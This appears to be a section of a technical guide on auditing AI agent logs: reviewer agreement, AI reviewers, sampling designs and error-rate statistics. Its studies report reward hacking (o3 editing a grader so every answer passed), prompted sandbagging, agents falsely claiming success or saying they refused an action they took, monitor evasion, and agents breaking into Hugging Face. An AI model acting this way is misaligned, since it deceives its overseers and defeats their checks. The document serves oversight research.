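Suppose reviewer A marks 12 of 400 sessions as containing errors, reviewer B marks 10, and six sessions appear on both lists. They agree on 390 sessions, or 97.5%, but their kappa score, which discounts agreement by chance, is only 0.53. The overlap is more useful because it can be used to estimate A's sensitivity, the share of sessions with errors that A catches. A marked six of the ten sessions that B marked, so the capture–recapture estimate is about 60%, if B's marks are all correct and the two reviewers' misses are independent.

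People with similar training, however, tend to miss the same things. One video in the study by Dong and colleagues explained cell division but put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts, scoring independently, accepted the explanation as essentially correct, while the AI found the mistake. Treating the experts' agreement as evidence of accuracy would have led to a confident but wrong conclusion, because they shared the same gap in knowledge.

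Agreement can also rise because reviewers have received the same advice. After those experts saw the AI's scores, their agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on a kappa-like scale. Their accuracy also improved, but their agreement would have risen even if they had followed wrong advice. Two reviewers who use the same AI assistant should therefore not count as independent.

A second reviewer is more informative if their strengths differ from the first reviewer's. Shi and colleagues found that people and an AI model shared fewer errors (correlation 0.41) than two AI models did (0.60). For agent sessions, a database specialist and a developer who knows the product may make a better pair than two developers from the same team.

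In the example, the reviewers disagree on ten sessions, each marked by only one of them. A third person can decide whether each mark is a false alarm or an error that the other reviewer missed. These decisions show which mistake each reviewer tends to make. The 384 sessions that neither marked may still contain errors, so the team should include some of them in the stronger reviewer's sample.

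## Automated reviewers checked against a human sample

People can read only a few hundred of the example company's 9,100 uninterrupted sessions, but an AI model can read them all. Whether the model can replace human sampling depends on how accurate it is, and tests of AI reviewers have produced very different results.

### Finding deliberate misconduct

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built *MALT* (2025), a collection of agent logs for testing AI reviewers. It holds 10,919 runs on software and research tasks, 2,690 of which people reviewed. It concentrates on reward hacking, where an agent exploits a flaw in the task or its grading instead of doing the work, and sandbagging, where an agent deliberately does worse than it could. The best AI reviewers of 2025 caught 80% to 90% of the misconduct when the threshold was set so that they wrongly flagged 5% of clean runs.

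In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran the test with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false alarm rate, the strongest model caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one run that every model recognised, OpenAI's o3 was given programming problems to solve, noticed that it shared a code library with the grader, and edited the grading function so that every answer passed.

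OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary that appears to describe the same study, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking, with 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. With a 5% false alarm rate, that ratio implies that about one run in 30 contained misconduct, which is close to the 3% residual error rate in the running example. On the company's 9,100 sessions, such a reviewer would catch about 268 of 273 bad sessions and wrongly mark about 441 clean ones. Counting every marked session as bad would give an error rate of 7.8% when the true rate was 3%.

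The 98% probably overstates how well the reviewers perform, because METR found its cases by looking for suspiciously high scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and having a model help classify runs. Reward hacking that left none of these clues is less likely to be in the collection, which is verification bias again. METR found no natural sandbagging, so it instructed a Claude model to sabotage tasks and had another model edit the instruction out of the recorded reasoning. METR says these prompted examples are often obvious.

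Deliberate misconduct is also only a small part of what an audit looks for. Most of the complaints Tang and colleagues collected from developers were about agents violating instructions or misreading requests, and an agent that has misread a request has no scheme to reveal in its reasoning.

### Confident closing messages

Agents sometimes report work as finished when it isn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer service runs, in which a program compares the final database with the correct result. Agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of these (36%) the agent claimed success in its closing message.

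Advani then gave five AI judges a balanced set of about 300 runs and asked them, with five different prompts, whether the agent had completed its task. The score is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Judge | Best score under any prompt |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.640 |
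| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 |
| o3-mini | 0.554 |
| GPT-4o | 0.545 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.538 |

Sonnet did best when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving judges the full task specification, which the agent had not seen, did not help. For the three judges that Advani analysed more closely, completion scores were 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent used wording such as "successfully" than when it admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. As a result, all five judges tended to rate honest failures below false successes. A company that ranked its agents with such a judge would favour the ones that misreport their work.

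A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs did much better, scoring 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. If people could check only 10% of runs, the runs the classifier rated most suspicious would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge and 10% for a random selection. The comparison slightly favors the classifier, which was trained on runs with known outcomes, while the judges had no training examples. The classifier also depends on the vocabulary of its field. Its score fell to roughly 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, though adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new field recovered most of the loss.

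When most runs fail, a judge can be highly accurate without being able to tell failures from successes. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, had the open model Mistral-24B judge 660 similar runs, and it called 99% of them failures. Since 596 of the runs had failed, it was right about nine times in ten. But its probabilities scored only 0.43 at ranking failed runs above successful ones, where chance is 0.5.

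### Fixed rules

Teams can also check logs with fixed rules, which are cheap to run and always give the same result for the same log. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) tested several such rules on agents solving arithmetic problems with a calculator set to return a wrong result in 15% of calls. One rule counted any repeat of an earlier calculation as the agent verifying its work.

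That rule agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 runs, or 83%. However, the reviewer found real verification in only six of the 81, so a rule that never reported any would have agreed on 75. The kappa score was 0.29. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the rule counted something as verification that the reviewer did not, such as when an agent stuck in a loop repeated the same calculation.

The rule also missed agents that recovered without repeating anything. In one run, the calculator gave 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 continued with 6. Opus silently replaced 57% of the wrong results that the researchers could trace. By contrast, a rule that compared the final answer with the correct number matched the reviewer every time. Fixed rules work well for questions with exact answers, but most questions about whether somebody should have intervened don't have one.

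### Whether newer models review better

Advani's judges were old by the end of 2026, and some were older than the agents they judged, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so current models may well do better. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tested how well three monitors could tell reward hacking from honest failure. As agents, the three had solved 9, 2 and 0 of 10 clean versions of the underlying task, and the most capable one was best at telling the two apart. That makes sense, since a reviewer that can't do the work will have trouble recognising when another agent has done it dishonestly.

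The 98% that OpenTools credits to GPT-5 is no evidence that newer reviewers are better, however, because GPT-5 was one of the two models METR had already tested a year earlier. Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to classify the logs. A different prompt would probably have solved this, but the researchers wanted to keep METR's. Because a newer reviewer may not be more accurate, a team that upgrades has to measure accuracy again.

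### Checking the end state

A log records what the agent did and said, but the result may be in a database that the reviewer never sees. In Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a customer asks an AI travel agent for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty. ThinkingBox, Microsoft's test environment, catches this by comparing the records left at the end of the run with those a correct run would leave. The test accepts any sequence of steps that produces the right records.

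In that example, a careful reader could spot the problem, because the log contains no step that changes the booking. It is harder to spot when the agent does make a change and the system accepts it. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 business tasks 20 times per model and sorted the failures of 14 models by their main cause. On average, 10.3% of a model's failures were runs in which the agent made a valid change that left the records wrong, for instance by updating the wrong customer. Combining those shares with each model's failure rate gives the proportion of all runs affected:

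| Agent | Runs that failed | Failures with a valid call but wrong records | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.7% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.6% | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.8% | 8.9% | 3.6% |
| o3-pro | 80.7% | 27.8% | 22.4% |

The strongest recent models rarely fail in this way. Most of their failures involved a tool error or failed lookup that the agent didn't recover from, and those show up in the log. With a weaker agent such as o3-pro, more than a fifth of all runs could produce wrong records and still pass a monitor that only checked whether tool calls had succeeded.

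Some errors leave nothing suspicious in the log. In a chemistry task, Adeniji and colleagues sometimes made a lookup tool return a wrong value for a molecule's energy. Agents used the wrong value in 681 of the 702 cases the researchers could trace. Without the correct value, neither a person nor an AI model reading the log would know that anything was wrong.

End-state checks are limited too, because somebody has to specify the correct result in advance, which is practical for a benchmark but not for ordinary requests. A company can still check particular claims automatically, for example by looking for a payment whenever an agent reports a refund. Advani has some indirect evidence that independent checking matters. False success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Telecom was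 the only field of that kind, so the difference may have other causes.

A correct end state also doesn't show that the agent got there properly. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues in which 27% to 78% of successful runs on a related benchmark broke a procedural rule, for example by skipping a required check. An auditor would count some of those as missed errors. Wrong records show that the agent made an error but not that a supervisor could have known, so a person still has to read the session before counting it.

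### The case for reading everything

A random sample is good for estimating an error rate but finds few of the individual errors. The company's 400 sampled sessions contain 12 of roughly 273 bad ones, and it can repair only those 12. An automated reviewer that checked every session and caught 90% of the bad ones would find about 246. It could also find errors too rare to appear reliably in a sample. If an agent leaks a password in one session in 3,000, the quarter contains about three leaks, and a sample of 400 has an 87% chance of containing none of them.

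Zhang's findings in Transluce's study of SWE-chat amount to about 95 cases of severe monitor evasion, while a random sample of 400 sessions would have contained about eight. A machine that reads sessions soon after they end, as OpenAI's monitor does, can also raise an alert while someone may still be able to limit the damage. Machine reading can be expensive, though. According to Hall and Thompson, METR spent roughly $400,000 on model use when it investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents had left about 1,300 logs, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments.

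Nobody knows how often an unchecked automated reviewer is wrong. A reviewer with a 5% false alarm rate would report 7.8% bad sessions where the true rate is 3%. With the best judge in Advani's test, people would have had to read 910 of the 9,100 sessions to find 13% of the false successes. A company that sees only the final count can't tell whether the reviewer is raising too many false alarms or missing most of the failures. If the count falls from 3% to 2%, the company also can't tell whether the agent improved or an update made its closing messages more confident.

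Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. These estimates depend on a correction for the auditors' mistakes.

### Correcting the machine's count

Prediction-powered inference combines a machine's verdicts on every session with people's verdicts on a random sample. Each verdict is 1 if the session contains a missed error and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is:

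estimated rate = machine's average over all sessions + average of (human verdict − machine verdict) in the sample

The second term is positive if the machine mostly misses errors and negative if it mostly raises false alarms. On average, this term removes the machine's bias, however inaccurate the machine is, because people checked the same kind of sessions the machine reviewed.

In the running example, people read 400 sessions and found 12 with errors. Suppose the automated reviewer flags 246 of the 9,100 sessions, or 2.7%. Among the 400, it flags ten of the 12 sessions with errors and no others. It missed two, so the correction adds 2/400, or 0.5 percentage points. The estimated rate is 3.2%, or about 292 sessions, compared with 3% from the human sample alone.

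The combined estimate is also more precise. The human estimate varies because another 400 sessions might have contained eight errors or 16. The machine has read every session in the quarter, so its average doesn't vary with the sample, and only the disagreements do. When errors and disagreements are both rare, the standard errors are approximately:

people alone: √(errors found) / sessions read

people and machine: √(disagreements) / sessions read

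| Disagreements in 400 sessions | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| People alone, 12 errors found | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 1.1 |

With two disagreements, people would have to read about 1,900 sessions by hand to get an equally precise estimate. With 12, the automated reviewer adds no precision. As a rule of thumb, it helps only if it disagrees with people in fewer sessions than people found errors, which is hard to achieve when errors are rare. The reviewer that catches 98% of errors but flags 5% of clean sessions would disagree with people in about 20 of the 400, nearly always because of a false alarm. Using its count in this way would make the estimate less precise than ignoring it.

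The team can avoid that loss by giving the machine a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

estimated rate = w × machine's average over all sessions + average of (human verdict − w × machine verdict)

With a weight of 0, the machine's verdicts have no effect, and with a weight of 1, the formula is the original one. The best weight is approximately the covariance of the human and machine verdicts divided by the variance of the machine verdicts. For the reviewer with many false alarms, that is about 0.38, and the standard error falls to 0.69 points, about the same as if people had read 600 sessions without the machine. If the team estimates the weight from the same 400 sessions, the result will look slightly more precise than it is.

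A standard error based on two disagreements is unreliable. The exact interval for 2 in 400 runs from 0.06% to 1.8%. If missed errors are the machine's only mistakes, the true rate is therefore between about 2.8% and 4.5%, compared with 1.6% to 5.2% from the human sample alone. If people and machine never disagree in the sample, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but by the rule of three they could still disagree in up to 0.75% of all sessions.

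These figures describe one quarter's sessions. Applying them to the agent's future sessions treats the quarter as a sample, which raises the standard error in the case with two disagreements from 0.35 to about 0.40 points.

### What the correction requires

Human reviewers need to read their sample without seeing the machine's verdicts. In the study by Adeniji and colleagues, the reviewer could see the automatic labels and, for 67 of 90 runs, confirmed all of them in a single step. The researchers acknowledge that this favours agreement. Reviewing this way would make a machine look accurate and shrink the correction.

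The sample also has to be new. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, describes how teams repeatedly design and validate a scanner, a program that searches logs. Each round fits the scanner more closely to the validation sessions, so the team will see fewer disagreements there than in new sessions. Once the team has stopped changing the scanner, it should draw a new random sample and run the scanner on the sample and the full set with the same model and instructions. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists the right sample size for validating scanners as an open question. For estimating a rate, the formula above gives at least a rough answer.

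Finally, the method treats the human verdict as correct. Adeniji and colleagues gave 40 random runs to two annotators who could not see any labels. On whether the agent had verified its work, the annotators agreed with each other no better than the rule's labels had agreed with the original reviewer's (kappa was 0.29 in both cases). Correcting a machine towards either annotator would mostly have replaced its labels with that person's opinion. A team with unreliable reviewers should first clarify its definition of an error, then adjust for the reviewers' remaining mistakes as it would in an audit without an automated reviewer.

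### When the reviewer resembles the agent

An AI reviewer may be the same model as the agent or have learned from much of the same data, so it may accept the agent's mistakes as correct. If both treat an outdated command as safe, the agent will use it and the reviewer will pass it. Shi and colleagues compared two AI models from different companies, and the models still shared more errors with each other than people did with a model.

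When METR used AI agents to analyse the Hugging Face incident, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose log it was reading. The agents in those logs were also OpenAI's. Sol may have done this because it was related to those agents, but a model might do the same with any agent that explains itself well.

*How good are slop-vestigators?* tried to separate these explanations. Its researchers asked AI models to work out what had happened from records left by a swarm of OpenAI agents. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to trace the swarm to an internal OpenAI deployment. When the researchers replaced "OpenAI" and "GPT" with "Anthropic" and "Claude" throughout the data, OpenAI's models were also less likely than others to blame Anthropic. This suggests that OpenAI's models are generally weaker at tracing a swarm to its source,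 more than that they are loyal to their maker. A reviewer and an agent could still share blind spots, since those don't depend on the reviewer knowing who made the agent.

Using two AI reviewers from different companies is only a partial solution. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, a Claude judge and a GPT judge agreed on 87% to 98% of runs, depending on the agent, but their agreement doesn't show that they were right, just as it wouldn't for two human reviewers.

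A shared blind spot can also distort a choice between agents. Suppose two agents each make errors in 3% of sessions, and the second was made by the same company as the reviewer. The reviewer raises no false alarms, but it catches 90% of the first agent's errors and only 60% of the second's. The measured error rates will be 2.7% and 1.8%, so a customer may switch to the second agent even though both make errors equally often.

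If an automated reviewer misses more of one agent's errors than another's, a human sample can correct for this, provided the company draws one for each agent and calculates each correction separately. Proving that the reviewer has this bias takes more data. In 400 sessions from each agent, people would find about 12 errors per agent, and the reviewer might miss one from one agent and five from the other. A gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time even if the reviewer were equally good at both. Planting 50 known errors in each agent's sessions would give a clearer comparison, provided people choose the errors. Errors invented by the reviewer's model family would probably be ones the reviewer can already find.

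## Choosing an audit rate and design

A company that wants a credible residual error rate has to make most of its decisions before anyone reads a session. These include a list of the sessions it could sample, a written rule for what counts as a missed error, a precision target and a sampling method. If it changes any of these after reviewers start reading, the results can influence the method.

### Listing the sessions

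Sessions missing from the list can't enter the estimate. Financial auditors face the same problem. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, notes that confirming a company's recorded debts can't be relied on to reveal unrecorded ones.

Records of agent sessions can be missing when a company samples them. Developers run Codex in scheduled jobs and automated code checks, and OpenAI offers an option to do so without saving a session file. Anthropic says Claude Code keeps transcripts on the user's machine for 30 days by default, so a company that relied on those files and sampled at the end of a quarter would find about two thirds of them gone. Sampling every week avoids this loss.

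Monitoring software may also discard sessions. Sentry's *Sampling Strategies* explains that its tool decides whether to record a run when the run starts, and that dropping a run loses every step in it. Because this decision comes before anything can go wrong, the recorded runs are still a fair sample if every run was equally likely to be kept. They are less useful for investigating a particular failure, because the tool may not have recorded it.

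Billing records can serve as an independent check on the list of sessions, since the company usually pays for runs that left no log. The audit should report the number of sessions without a log beside the error rate, which doesn't cover them. The list should also include background and unattended runs, in a separate group because nobody was there to interrupt them.

### Precision and reviewers' time

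The written rule should cover the conditions for a warranted intervention, the cut-off score for doubtful cases and the severity grades. How precise the estimate needs to be depends on the company's decision. Suppose the company will require its agent to get approval before acting if the residual error rate exceeds 5%. A sample of 400 with 12 errors gives an interval of 1.6% to 5.2%, which doesn't quite rule out a rate above 5%. Estimating a 3% rate to within one percentage point either way would mean reading about 1,000 of the 9,100 sessions.

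Auditing a session takes a lot of time. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human judgements on agent runs, needed about 20 minutes for a customer service run and 30 minutes for a data analysis run that involved coding. They saw an AI judge's suspected errors beside each run, so reading without that help could well take longer. *MAADBench* (2026) compares labelling costs across several datasets. One took about 27.5 minutes per run for each annotator, and another took 115 minutes per run because four people checked the first annotator's work. At the paper's assumed wage of $20 an hour, that time costs about $9 and $38 respectively. A developer who can judge a coding session will usually cost more.

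At half an hour per session, reading 400 sessions takes 200 hours and reading 1,000 takes 500. A company may therefore prefer to get more information from the sessions it has time to read.

### Dividing sessions by risk

In a simple random sample, every session has the same chance of selection. In a stratified sample, the company divides sessions into groups called strata and samples each group separately, as the IRS does with tax returns. It has to assign each session to a group using facts it knows before anyone reads the session, such as whether the agent could change live systems.

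Suppose 900 of the 9,100 sessions are high-risk by such a rule and 15% of them contain a missed error, compared with 1.7% of the other 8,200. The two groups then contain about 135 and 139 bad sessions, so a tenth of the sessions account for half of the errors. A method called Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall estimate for a fixed number of sessions. The number read in each group is proportional to:

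group size × √(error rate × (1 − error rate))

This comes to about 321 for the high-risk group and 1,060 for the others, so the company should read 93 high-risk sessions and 307 others. The standard error falls from about 0.85 to 0.76 percentage points, the same as with a simple random sample of about 500 sessions. The gain is modest because most of the uncertainty comes from the larger group of 8,200 sessions, where errors are rare.

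Other studies also found modest gains. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that varying the sampling rate between two strata cuts human reviews by up to 12.9%, in a case where the AI judge is much more reliable in one than in the other. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimated GPT-5.5's score on an academic test from 200 human-checked answers, grouped by the model's confidence. The typical error was 2.46 points when each group's share of the checks matched its size and 2.41 under Neyman allocation. Checking the same number of answers in every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because many checks went to small groups.

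A company won't know its error rates in advance. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) recommends estimating them from a random pilot sample, then using the results to choose a second sample. A wrong guess about the rates does little harm. If the high-risk sessions in the example were no worse than the others, the split of 93 and 307 would give a standard error of 0.89 points instead of 0.85, and the estimate would still be right on average.

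The best split also depends on how long sessions take to read. If a high-risk session takes an hour and any other session takes 20 minutes, the best use of 200 hours is to read 69 high-risk sessions and 393 others. This split comes from dividing each group's figure by the square root of its reading time per session.

### Weighting the results

Reading a larger share of the high-risk sessions means that the company can't simply divide the errors by the sessions read. Each sampled session needs a sampling weight, the number of sessions it stands for:

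| Group | Sessions | Read | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 900 | 93 | 9.7 | 14 | 135 |
| Other | 8,200 | 307 | 26.7 | 5 | 134 |
| Total | 9,100 | 400 | | 19 | 269 (3.0%) |

Without weights, the rate would be 19 in 400, or 4.75%, more than 1.5 times the weighted estimate. Changing one verdict in the larger group moves the estimated total by almost 27 sessions. The 95% interval for the weighted rate is about 1.5% to 4.4%, but this is the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, a rough method when one group contributes only five errors.

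To calculate the weights, the company must record each session's chance of selection when it draws the sample. For its error analysis, *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares software for running agents, drew 60 runs that lost marks and 20 with full marks for each combination of model and software. It kept the selection probabilities, so a researcher can still estimate how common an error is across all the runs.

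### Reviews prompted by warning signs

Some teams read only sessions that look suspicious, such as those where a command failed repeatedly. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) compared this approach with random selection on simulated customer service conversations. Its rules looked for patterns such as a user rephrasing a request or an agent repeating the same tool call. Three annotators read 100 runs chosen by these rules, 100 long conversations and 100 random runs in one mixed queue, without knowing how each had been selected.

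The annotators found something a developer could learn from in 82% of the runs chosen by the rules and 54% of the random ones, so the rules are a good way to find problems. But 52% of the rule-selected runs had failed, compared with 37% of the random runs, so a failure rate estimated from the rule-selected runs would be much too high. Among the long conversations, 70% had failed. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their rules won't pick out a fluent, unremarkable conversation with a wrong result, and a supervisor is likely to miss that kind of error too.

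Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, financial auditors may test items because they look suspicious or risky, but the results "cannot be projected to the entire population". hamel.dev's *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* recommends keeping some random runs in every batch to cover what such selection misses.

Triggered reviews can contribute to an estimate if the company treats them as a group. Suppose a fixed rule flags 150 of the 9,100 sessions and 60 of them contain a missed error. Reviewers could read all 150, plus 250 drawn at random from the other 8,950:

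| Design | Sessions read | Average number of bad sessions found | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 400 | 12 | 0.85 |
| Strata in proportion to size (40 high-risk, 360 other) | 400 | 12 | 0.83 |
| Strata with the best split (93 high-risk, 307 other) | 400 | 19 | 0.76 |
| All flagged sessions and 250 random others | 400 | 66 | 0.95 |
| Flagged sessions only | 150 | 60 | No estimate |

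The design with the flagged sessions finds more than five times as many errors as the simple random sample, but its estimate of the rate is less precise because most of the errors are in the unflagged sessions, and reviewers read fewer of those. A company that mainly wants to repair damage might accept the lower precision, but one that wants to compare two agents probably shouldn't.

### Detecting a problem and estimating its rate

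Finding one error requires far fewer sessions than measuring how common errors are. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, the proposal to check whether researchers understand their AI-written work, calculates how many random audits are needed to find at least one failure:

| Share of audits that would fail | 50% chance of a finding | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
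| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The proposal therefore describes 17 audits a quarter as a modest number that would reveal a widespread loss of understanding. One failed audit is enough for that purpose, because it leads to closer scrutiny. But if four of the 17 audits failed, the exact confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 7% to 50%, so the company would know that it had a problem but not how widespread it was.

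The same calculation for a 3% residual error rate gives 152 sessions for a 99% chance of finding at least one error. Estimating the rate well takes more sessions, because the relative precision depends on the number of errors found. Reviewers need to find about 16 errors to bring the standard error down to a quarter of the estimate, which takes roughly 530 sessions at a 3% rate and about 53,000 at 0.03%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem with security flaws in AI-written code, where 2,000 test runs typically produce no failures and so are too few to estimate the rate.

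The figures in the table hold only if auditors choose work at random, without using warning signs, and if one failure doesn't make another more likely. The proposal lets auditors drop a candidate they think is low-risk, unless the random draw selected it. Agent audits need the same restriction.

### One clean run

One session in which the agent did a task well can mislead reviewers into clearing that type of task. *No Task Fails Every Time* tested how misleading one session can be by running each task 8 to 32 times. It compared the database before and after each run, which identified damage without anyone having to judge the log.

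No combination of model and task caused damage on every run. Among the 13 damaging combinations in the main pool, 80% of runs were clean on average. Among five damaging combinations with models that the researchers had held back for confirmation, the average was 57.5%. The most capable model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, damaged records in 5 of 32 runs of a task that required a board's approval before an irreversible change. An auditor who read one of those runs would have an 84% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need to read about 18 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

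The researchers built the tasks to produce damage in some runs and not others, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary office work. But wherever an agent's behaviour varies, one clean run doesn't show that the next will be clean. A company should therefore keep every type of task in the audit pool, even if the last session went well. Reviewers should also check the resulting records where they can, because an agent may misreport what it did. In 12 of 16 runs of the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B said it had refused to make the change but made it anyway.

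### Sessions that share a cause

Sessions can resemble each other because they share a user, a task, a prompt or a model version. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, show how much this can matter. They used agents to extract values from the datasheets of electronic components and built a detector for cases where an agent hadn't properly consulted the document. The detector raised no flags on 207 clean extractions, which limits its false alarm rate:

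| What counts as independent | Number | 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every extraction | 207 | 1.4% |
| Every combination of claim and model | 74 | 4.0% |
| Every claim in the datasheets | 25 | About 11% |

The 207 extractions were repeated attempts by three models at the same 25 claims. If the detector tends to behave the same way each time an agent looks up the same claim, the repeats add little information, and the limit is closer to 11% than to 1.4%. These figures are for the detector's false alarms, not the agents' errors, but the same reasoning applies to an audit that finds no missed errors.

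The size of the effect depends on how alike the related sessions are. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if related sessions are no more alike than others and 1 if they always have the same outcome. When reviewers read m sessions from each task, the sample is worth approximately:

number of sessions read / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In *No Task Fails Every Time*, ρ was about 0.21 for damage across 100 combinations of model and task. At that value, reading 400 sessions, 20 from each of 20 tasks, would give about as much information as reading 80 independent sessions.

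Drawing sessions individually largely avoids this problem for the quarter just ended, but it returns when the company compares agents or predicts how an agent will do on new work. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, eight equally good systems attempted ten tasks from each of 40 code repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced a false difference between systems in 18.8% of simulation runs, compared with 3.5% when each repository was treated as the unit.

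The company should record the user, task, prompt template and model version of every session it draws. If a scheduled job runs the same prompt every night, its 90 sessions a quarter can form their own stratum, from which reviewers read only a few. Sessions on one model version also share that version's faults, and reading more of them won't show how the next version will behave.

### Repeated looks and model updates

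Audit results arrive gradually, and managers will want to see them before the quarter ends. An ordinary 95% interval is designed for one look at a fixed number of sessions. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of 3,000 runs each, recalculating the interval after every run. The intervals contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. A manager who checks daily and acts as soon as the interval looks decisive will therefore often act on chance variation.

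A confidence sequence is a series of intervals designed to contain the true rate at every look. In the simulation it did so in 99.5% of audits, but its final interval was wider on average than the ordinary one. A simpler option is to fix a few looks in advance and split the 5% risk evenly among them. With four looks, each interval would have 98.75% confidence and be about 27% wider than an ordinary one.

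A confidence sequence's guarantee holds for one unchanged agent working on independently drawn tasks. A model update therefore ends the sequence, and so can changes the company doesn't notice. During Ye and Lin's study, a change to the software hosting an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, stopped it from calling tools properly when a tool's instructions were long. Every request still returned a success code, so the fault was visible only in the log of individual calls.

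After a known update, reviewers should start a new count and sample more heavily for a while. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) concludes that the audit rate mainly determines how quickly a team notices trouble. In the paper's simulations of a system that began to exploit its tests, a 40% audit rate detected the change 96% of the time, with a median delay of 3.5 periods.

### Blind reviewers and users' privacy

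Reviewers should receive all sessions in one shuffled queue, as the annotators did in the study by Chen and colleagues. Reviewers who know a session is high-risk will probably look harder, so their sensitivity will differ between the groups the company wants to compare. The queue should also hide the user's name and any automated verdict.

Hiding names also protects users, whose sessions can contain private messages, customer data and passwords. A program can remove much of this data before a reviewer opens the log, but it may also remove evidence, such as the address an agent sent a file to. Reviewers can ask a custodian outside the audit to check such details. The company should tell users about the audit and delete its copies of the logs once the verdicts are final. It should follow the rule in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a failed audit must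 not harm anyone's performance review. Otherwise, people have a reason to use the option that saves no session file.

Some customers can't or won't share their sessions. Anthropic, for instance, lets enterprise customers choose not to have their Claude Code data retained. A company that lets users exclude sessions should count the exclusions and report them with the sessions that left no log.

### A monthly plan

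The example company has about 3,030 uninterrupted sessions a month, of which 300 are high-risk, and about 300 interrupted ones. Every Monday, a program lists the sessions that ended in the previous week, compares the list with the bills and draws one in ten of the high-risk sessions (weight 10) and one in 27 of the others (weight 27). It copies the drawn sessions to the reviewers' queue before the originals expire.

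| Reviewers read each month | Sessions | Hours | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random high-risk sessions | 30 | 15 | Residual error rate |
| Random other sessions | 101 | 50 | Residual error rate |
| Random interrupted sessions | 50 | 25 | Miss rate |
| Sessions with planted errors | 4 | 2 | Reviewers' sensitivity |
| Sessions that the first reviewer passed, reread slowly | 20 | 20 | Reviewers' sensitivity to real errors |
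| Marked sessions, reread by a second person | About 7 | 4 | Removing false alarms |
| Sessions flagged by warning signs | 20 | 10 | Finding and repairing damage |

The total is about 126 hours a month, most of one full-time job. The flagged sessions stay in the pool for the random draw, but they count towards the error rate only if drawn.

One month's random sample gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a 3% estimate could easily be 1% or 5%. The company should therefore use the monthly result as an alarm and publish a rate once a quarter, when the standard error is about 0.76 points. The table shows what the random sample can detect if reviewers find every error in the sessions they read:

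| Change in the agent's work | Chance of detection in a month | Chance of detection in a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of error in 1 session in 50 appears at least once in the sample | 93% | Over 99% |
| A new kind of error in 1 session in 100 appears at least once | 73% | 98% |
| A new kind of error in 1 session in 1,000 appears at least once | 12% | 33% |
| The residual error rate doubles from 3% to 6%, a significant rise from the previous period | 27% | 64% |
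| The rate rises from 3% to 4%, a significant change from the previous period | 8% | 14% |

If reviewers find only 60% of the errors, the 73% falls to 55%.

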